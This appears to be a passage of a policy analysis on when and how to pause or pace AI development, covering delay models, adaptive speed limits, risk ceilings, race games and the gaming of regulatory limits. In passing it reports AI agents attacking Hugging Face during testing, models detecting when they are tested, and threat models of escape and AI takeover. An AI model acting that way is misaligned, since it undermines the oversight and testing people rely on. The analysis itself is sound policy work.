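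(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so when *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misread, because it compares launching now with never launching. Someone facing a 90% risk today might do much better by waiting for it to fall. Bostrom therefore works out the best delay. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. With yearly death rates of *m*₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after it (1 in 1,400), the delay that maximises average life expectancy is

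*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Some of his results are:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
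| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is 8 months when the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, whereas Binder's condition gave 14 years for almost the same inputs. The two models differ mainly in what they count as a loss during the wait. The 14-year example includes only the risk of catastrophe, which is 0.5% a year, while Bostrom's model includes every death, and about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. Most of the urgency in his model therefore comes from ordinary illness and old age, which civilisation as a whole survives.

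### How the assumptions change the delay

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The figures below are for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| In addition, life with superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
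| In addition, extra years matter less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting later years lengthens the delay because the centuries of extra life lose most of their value, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. But if life after superintelligence is much better, discounting can shorten the delay, because people want the better life to start sooner.

The longest delays in this table, in the second row, reduce the risk at launch only to about 15%. Under the assumptions in the last row, the risk at launch is about 18% if the initial risk is 20%, and about 21% if the initial risk is 50%. People who follow that version of the model accept roughly a one-in-five chance that everyone dies, because they would lose more than they gained by waiting for a lower risk.

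Different people would also prefer different dates. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose than the young and comfortable, who can more easily wait. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier date than his main results do.

### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks progress will probably be fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental tasks. Researchers could then study the system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

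If AGI already exists, the best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so these lengths largely reflect the invented schedule and are not evidence that a year or so would be enough in practice. The more general lesson is more reliable: people should wait while safety research is going well and launch when it slows down.

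In the model, it can also be best to speed up before the pause. Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and the risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If people could choose when to reach AGI, the best plan would be to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

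The advice to reach AGI quickly and pause before launch depends on some optimistic assumptions. One is that racing to AGI wouldn't make anyone less able to stop once they had built it. Bostrom admits that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, which leaves little room for a pause of more than a year unless its rivals stop too. Another assumption is that a finished system is fairly safe to keep in a laboratory. Bostrom considers a version of his model in which the death rate doubles once AGI exists, which shortens the pause. But the chance that AI kills everyone still applies only at launch, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. If a system can escape before anyone decides to release it, building AGI carries some of the risk too.

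A late pause still has some advantages. A very early one gives researchers less to work with, and Bostrom warns that if people pause too soon and nothing seems to come of it, they may refuse to pause again when it would help.

### Future generations

Critics object most strongly to leaving out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) finds this strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people that the far future matters enormously. In the discussion below Bostrom's paper, another critic argues that people now alive do care whether humanity continues. Nuclear waste policies are designed for hundreds of years ahead, and politicians would be horrified to hear that everyone had become infertile, even if everyone now alive could live out their lives happily.

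Bostrom replied that governments are closer to serving their present citizens than to counting all possible future people equally, and that they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for living people. He also defended working out what follows from one moral view at a time, as he had done in earlier papers for the view that future people count too. This is a good defence of writing the paper but a weaker guide to policy, because a government can care less about future people than about present ones without being indifferent to extinction.

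The short delays depend on giving almost no weight to humanity's future, and even a little concern for it makes them much longer. When a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 8 months and the risk at launch is about 19%. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, the same formula would let them wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall to about 6%. That wait would still be terrible, since nearly a quarter of the people alive today would die before the launch.

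The model's result also doesn't depend on how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the chance of everyone dying could be replaced by the expected fraction of people who die. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 96% of people and give the other 4% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average would be 56 years, compared with 40 without a launch, so under the model launching would be better than never launching. Almost nobody would accept this, and anyone who finds a 96% chance of extinction more acceptable needs a reason other than the average, which is the same in both cases.

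### Consent

Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, which even he thinks goes a bit too far. He suspects most people would not accept a high risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to tell them they are confused about what they want.

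The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a heart patient accepts a risk to their own life, while a company launching superintelligence accepts one for everybody. Bostrom himself finds that the old and the young would prefer different launch dates, so there is no single patient to ask. He also points out that governments usually consider only their own citizens, but this does not show that they are entitled to risk everyone else's lives.

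Consent is a problem for a pause too. Someone dying of a disease that AI could soon cure has not agreed to wait, and an international treaty could bind billions of people who never voted for it. A worldwide majority could settle the question for those who accept majority rule, but only if it were free to choose either to pause or to go ahead.

### The assumed medical gains

The model also assumes that superintelligence would quickly bring enormous medical gains, and that people won't get them any other way. If only half the population received the new treatments, average life expectancy would still be 720 years, and the limit would fall only from 97% to about 94%. The size of the gains matters much more. If they added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would fall to 33%.

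Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments, even if only expected soon, could push the best launch date back considerably. For example, if the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because most people would live to see it. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

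This reply covers the case in which the treatments are on their way, but it treats their arrival as outside people's control. People could use today's AI for medical research during a pause on more capable systems. If that worked even moderately well, fewer people would die while waiting, and the case for hurrying would be weaker.

### The value of keeping options open

Setting a fixed launch date means ignoring what people might learn in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth postponing an irreversible step even when it looks good on average. If people wait to build a dam that would permanently destroy a valley, they can still build it later unless they learn that the valley is worth more. The extra value of being able to act on new information is called *option value*.

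An example on Table A's scale, with invented numbers, shows where it comes from. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe. Launching it leads to a very good future, worth 100, if it is safe and to extinction, worth 0, if it isn't. Never launching it leads to an ordinary future, worth 70. Waiting a year costs 2 points. The expected values are:

- Launch now: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch: 80 − 2 = 78
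- Wait a year, learn whether the system is safe, and launch only if it is: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 − 2 = 92

The option value is 14 points, the difference between 92 and 78. It comes entirely from cases where people learn that the system is dangerous and don't launch it. If a rival will launch the same system anyway, or if the company would ignore a bad result, waiting is worth only 78. If people could safely switch off a dangerous system after launch, they might as well find out by launching it.

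People learn much less from real tests. In a version of Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Average risk at launch without tests | Average risk at launch with tests |
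|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later progress of 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Later progress of 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

In the second scenario, testing shortens the wait and raises the average risk, because good results let people launch early. By the model's standards, testing still makes people better off on average, but only by about 3–4%, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are rare and weak. Real tests might be worse than he assumes, since systems like OpenAI's Astra can often detect when someone is testing them.

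### Whether a pause can be undone

The case for waiting assumes that people can still go ahead later. Some parts of a pause are easy to undo. A company that stops training a model still has its staff, chips and data, so it can start again the next day. But nobody can reverse extinction, and a company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

But a pause also has lasting effects. People die while waiting for a cure, a country that loses its lead may never regain it, and officials with the power to inspect every data centre may refuse to give it up.

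Bostrom warns that people might postpone a launch again and again without ever deciding against it. This could happen even if everyone involved was consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few decades. After those decades, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Competition would probably prevent these repeated delays, but a single international authority with wide discretion would have no competitors.

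The danger of a pause becoming permanent therefore depends on who pauses. When a leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, the pause ends as soon as a rival catches up. A government moratorium can outlast its purpose, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI rather than a technical judgement. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the hardest to undo because development can't continue anywhere else. Looser enforcement makes a permanent ban less likely but leaves development to secret projects and countries that refuse to join.

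The option-value example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a chance *s* that the pause never ends and leaves people with an ordinary future, worth 68 after the 2-point cost of waiting. Waiting is still better than launching now if

92 × (1 − *s*) + 68 × *s* > 80,

so if *s* is below 50%. If a failed pause would instead lead to a lasting collapse of civilisation, worth 20 before the cost, *s* has to be below about 16%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a pause doesn't have to be perfectly reversible to be worthwhile. It needs a good chance of producing useful information, and a low chance of ending in something much worse than an ordinary future.

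### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A complete halt can also cut off information, because people learn some things only by building and using a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model two ways of learning. *Learning by doing* comes from developing or deploying the technology further, which is risky because no one can undo it. *Learning by waiting* comes with time, as when a side effect takes years to appear, but waiting delays the technology's benefits.

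In their model, a company decides how far to take a technology that is either good or bad for society. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. It is also more willing to take risks than society, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants, so it looks for a rule that does as well as possible in the worst case.

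Under the best rule, the regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in direct control, and makes that path a ceiling. The company can do what it likes below the ceiling, without paying a tax, but may never go above it. As new evidence arrives, the regulator raises the ceiling faster or more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an *adaptive speed limit*.

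They prove that no other rule offers a better guarantee. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path would achieve. The speed limit always achieves at least as much, because a company keener on risk than society will go slower than the limit only if it sees a good reason to, such as private evidence of danger or a chance that bad news will arrive soon. In those cases, society benefits from the delay too.

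Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator can't switch to another rule that is never worse and sometimes better. They show that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and as good as possible in the worst case. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), they reach a similar conclusion about a quantity limit that changes with the evidence, and find that without robust regulation the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

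The results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scales. The speed limit must then account for both the information gained and the safety work done while waiting, which makes it similar to Binder's trade-off.

The theorems favour a speed limit that responds to evidence over a fixed date or a permanent ban, but how strict it should be depends on how likely the technology is to be bad and how quickly people can find out whether it is. A pause is an adaptive speed limit set at the current level of technology, and a very high limit is almost the same as letting companies continue.

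The model also has only one company and a regulator that can always enforce its rule. It leaves out foreign rivals, secret projects and wars over enforcement, so the only downside of waiting is that the benefits arrive later. The result applies best to a government regulating companies within its own borders, or to a group of countries that can already prevent cheating. For a country whose rivals ignore the limit, slowing down may preserve fewer options than it does in the model, because a rival can take the irreversible step.

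## Committing to a risk limit or a deadline in advance

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes as evidence arrives, so it needs a regulator who can judge the evidence well at every stage. People often prefer to set a rule in advance because they doubt they will judge well at the time. Companies will press for permission to continue, and a government that fears losing a race will want to grant it.

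A *risk ceiling* caps the chance of catastrophe in each month, which limits the danger of continuing development. A *delay limit* caps how many months development may be delayed, which limits the danger of falling behind a less careful rival. Either promise is fairly easy to keep on its own, but keeping both is hard. A company that develops at full speed never exceeds its delay limit, and one that stops early, while its models are still fairly harmless, can stay under most risk ceilings.

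### A cap of 1% a month

The best-known ceiling is an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The US government would require each leading company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, mainly the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. If every company stays exactly at the cap and their risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is:

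| Period | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 3% |
| One year | 11% | 30% |
| 18 months | 17% | 42% |
| 30 months | 26% | 60% |

The forecasters reached 1% by working backwards from a total risk. In their example, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the chance of a takeover during that time is 75%. They suppose that regulation could cut that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk per month for 18 months, the total risk is roughly 40%. But the regulation is also supposed to slow development. If it added a year, the same cap would allow a total risk of 60%, and holding the total to 40% would require an average below 0.6% a month per company.

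The AI Futures Project admits that the cap is enormously high by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is about 14,000 times higher, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. The forecasters still think companies might find it extremely difficult to keep the risk that low, because progress would be so rapid that a training run could easily produce a model more capable than anyone expected.

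A cap on each company also does not limit the number of companies. A fourth company would raise the total yearly risk from 30% to 38%. The government could cap the total instead, but it would then have to divide the allowed risk among competitors.

### How much delay a leader can afford

The delay limit depends on how quickly a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. A limit of about a year is therefore a reasonable guess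 for a country acting alone.

The limit has to apply at every stage, because a rival could overtake the company at any of them. Gan therefore requires each milestone to arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date, even if the company would make up a longer delay later.

### Whether both promises can hold

Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay without knowing how productive safety research will be. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45% goes to serving customers, 50% to making AI models more capable, and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and better AI models speed up the research that produces the next ones.

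Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against every later model as well as the current one:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual share of computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Returns diminish steeply, so moving all the computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

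Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures for development at full speed, which are 18 months and a 75% risk of catastrophe, and assumes that three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months. The risk limit is then about 4.9% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Gan permits a year of delay, so development may take at most 30 months.

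Simply operating the final model, with no safety knowledge at all, would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. The time needed to deal with that follows in three steps:

1. Dividing the hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
3. The safety work therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months only if safety research is about as productive as Gan assumes. If it were half as productive, the work would take over 34 months. Below 57% of the assumed productivity, no plan can meet both commitments. Productivity above 57% doesn't guarantee that a plan can, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the model.

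In Gan's solution, the company first puts everything into safety research for a year, while its computing power quadruples. It then repeats the original 18-month development path, which now takes one eighth of its computing power instead of half, so the rest can go to safety. Every milestone comes exactly 12 months later than on the original path. The company can keep both promises this way as long as productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. At that level, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If the assumed productivity is right, the chance is 2%. Whether any plan works between 57% and 69% of the assumed level is an open question.

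Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that this loses only 13% of the value of five years of service, because the later services would be worth so much more, but it is hard to imagine a company surviving that long without customers. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan with only 7.5 months of pure safety work, which would lose 4.1% of the five-year value and leave a risk of 8%. Good evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable.

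The plan also depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to stronger ones. If half the knowledge lost its value, the plan would need 107% of the assumed productivity, so it would fail even if Gan's productivity assumption were exactly right.

The 8% is mainly due to the plan's hazard staying well below the ceiling most of the time, rather than to the ceiling itself. A hazard of 4.9% a month would also stay within the ceiling, but over 30 months it adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would more directly control what people care about, though a company would need just as much time to learn how to meet it.

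### How a ceiling can raise the total risk

A company can also stay under a risk ceiling by slowing down just enough and moving the freed computing power into safety research. Gan simulates this and finds that it can backfire when safety research is weak, because the company then has to advance very slowly and spends years running models that are barely safe enough to meet the ceiling. A risk of 4.9% a month accumulates to 75% in about 28 months.

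| Productivity of safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 65% | 12 months |
| Half | 75% | 82% | 25 months |
| One quarter | 75% | 95% | 52 months |

These figures keep the full-speed risk at 75% in every row, which implies that the models are less dangerous when safety research is weaker. If the models are instead equally dangerous in every row, weaker research also raises the full-speed risk. At half the productivity, the ceiling then lowers the risk from 94% to 88%. At a quarter of the productivity, the ceiling still raises the risk, but only from 97.9% to 98.6%. So the ceiling does harm at half productivity only under the first assumption. Under both assumptions, the company misses the delay limit by a wide margin.

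If a rule fixes how companies use their computing power, the regulator knows roughly how long development will take but not how dangerous it will be, the reverse of a risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that at least 70% should serve customers and 25% should go to safety research. In Gan's version, such a rule lowers the risk by 15 percentage points when safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, whereas the ceiling raises it by 20. But if safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by about 5 points, because slower development leaves people exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

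### Judgements behind the numbers

Very little of this is based on measurement. The AI Futures Project's forecasters judged that development would take 18 months, that the risk would be 75% at full speed and 40% with good regulation, and that there would be a year to spare. Gan derived the 8.3% monthly effect of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would account for the whole fall from 75% to 40%. Gan also chose how steeply the danger rises with capability and how it divides between state and step hazard. The growth of computing power has better support, because the amount developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

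Many people would put the full-speed risk far below 75%. When Gan reruns the scenario at 25%, 10% and 5%, the 57% and 69% limits on productivity stay the same because the ceiling falls in proportion, to 0.18% a month for all three companies when the full-speed risk is 5%. If the ceiling stayed at its original level, it would be much easier to meet at these lower risks. A regulator who wants to cut the hazard by a given factor therefore needs to know how productive safety research is, whatever the starting level of danger.

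### A rival who also chooses

Gan's model represents the rival only as a number of months. A real rival decides whether to race, and its decision may depend on what the leader does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states, each of which can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses halts temporarily to make its system as safe as possible, and might still win afterwards. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that humanity loses control. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of experts.

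A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes all. Losing control costs both states *C*, which can be much larger than 1. Depending on these values and on how far ahead the leader is, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear losing control more than losing the race |
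| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each would pause if it expected the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than losing control |

The boundaries come from comparing expected values. Let *P* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Let *B* be the speed advantage from racing, which is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about the technology. Pausing is a state's best reply to a rival that pauses when

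*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1,

and to a rival that races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1.

These formulas give the following minimum values of *C*. The uncertainty is 0.1 and the winner takes all, except where the table says otherwise.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
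| The same, with *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same, with *W* = 1 and uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any *C* | 1.4 |
| Laggard facing that leader | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race are therefore in Preemption if *C* is below 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is above 8.9. At 8.9, the gap between a safe loss and losing control is about nine times the gap between a safe win and a safe loss. Anyone who thinks extinction is a hundred times worse than coming second should pause whatever the other side does. A smaller prize for winning and more uncertainty about whether the technology will work both make pausing easier.

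With unequal rivals, a value of 2 leads to Subversion, because the leader pauses anyway and the laggard doesn't. At 4, both pause. Widening the lead makes the laggard less willing to pause, which is a problem for governments that want to slow down while restricting a rival's chips. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes Amodei's September essay on these grounds, and argues that Subversion ends when the laggard takes the danger more seriously, not when it has fewer chips. This argument is right about the laggard's willingness to pause, but chip controls also make the laggard less likely to win if it races anyway.

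Each state's decision depends on how bad its leaders believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. Their evidence is weaker for the people who would now have to decide. Trump has called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and his view that whoever wins AI wins everything puts *W* at its maximum.

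The game also makes pausing look better than it is, because it leaves out the risks of war over enforcement, dictatorship and plague during a pause. Including them would raise the thresholds. Each state chooses only once, and the race ends when one wins, although in reality the loser might still build its own superintelligence.

In the Trust world, a commitment made in advance can decide the result. A government could promise to pause for as long as its rival does and to resume if the rival races. A delay limit makes the promise less risky, since the government would resume before its lead was gone. The AI Futures Project likewise suggests that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But such conditional commitments only work if each side can tell what the other is doing.

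### Who measures the risk

Under the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, several outside organisations would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would first have to agree on what to estimate, because an AI takeover would probably happen in steps. An early sign might be that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one that a billion people are dead. Early signs are more useful because governments could still act, but they are vaguer and harder to agree on.

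Experience would do little to correct the estimates. A company running a 3% monthly risk of catastrophe, three times the cap, would still have a 69% chance of getting through a year without one. A company exactly at the cap would have an 89% chance, so a year without a catastrophe would barely help tell them apart.

In 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about such limits (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a limit, and disagreed most strongly with letting AI companies set the limits alone. They generally thought that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk, and that companies may underestimate it, deliberately or not, to stay under a limit.

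The AI Futures Project has itself become more doubtful. In August its forecasters thought a risk ceiling was probably the ideal form of regulation, but hard to run well. They warned that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. In November, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the group's blog, argued against a closely related scheme, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. Westover expects that companies would continue to act dangerously, but with official approval. He compares the scheme to driving towards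 a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which is a bad plan even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

### Rules that count something else

Regulators could avoid estimating risk by limiting something they can measure, such as computing power or time. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. An inspector could verify the wait by checking dates. But Lifland estimates that even if the company kept this practice throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks.

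Companies may game limits that are defined by a number. In a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey, some participants warned that limits on the computing power used in training are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If companies had to spend 70% of their computing power on customers, a company could hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own models and count that firm as a customer. A company could also label capabilities research as safety research. The AI Futures Project would address this by requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work, so that any company that cheated would be helping its competitors. But companies might then keep their best methods out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

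Checking whether a foreign rival is complying is harder still. The New Indian Express reports that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because countries could not detect them from a distance. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A treaty that capped the pace of AI improvement would need inspectors inside data centres, or equipment that nobody has built yet.

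### Limits that loosen under pressure

A limit can also fail because the people who set it relax it when it becomes hard to keep. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project would also let the government relax its risk ceiling if China sped up.

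There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a developer loosen its risk limit if a rival is going to build the same system with fewer precautions, because holding back may only change who causes the catastrophe. But in a race, a developer can nearly always point to such a rival, and if each side loosens its limit because the other might, the limits restrain neither of them.

Gan's result means that governments should expect the risk ceiling and the delay limit to conflict. If safety research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator has to break one of them. It would be better to decide beforehand which one to break, and to have someone other than the companies that would benefit determine whether a rival has sped up.
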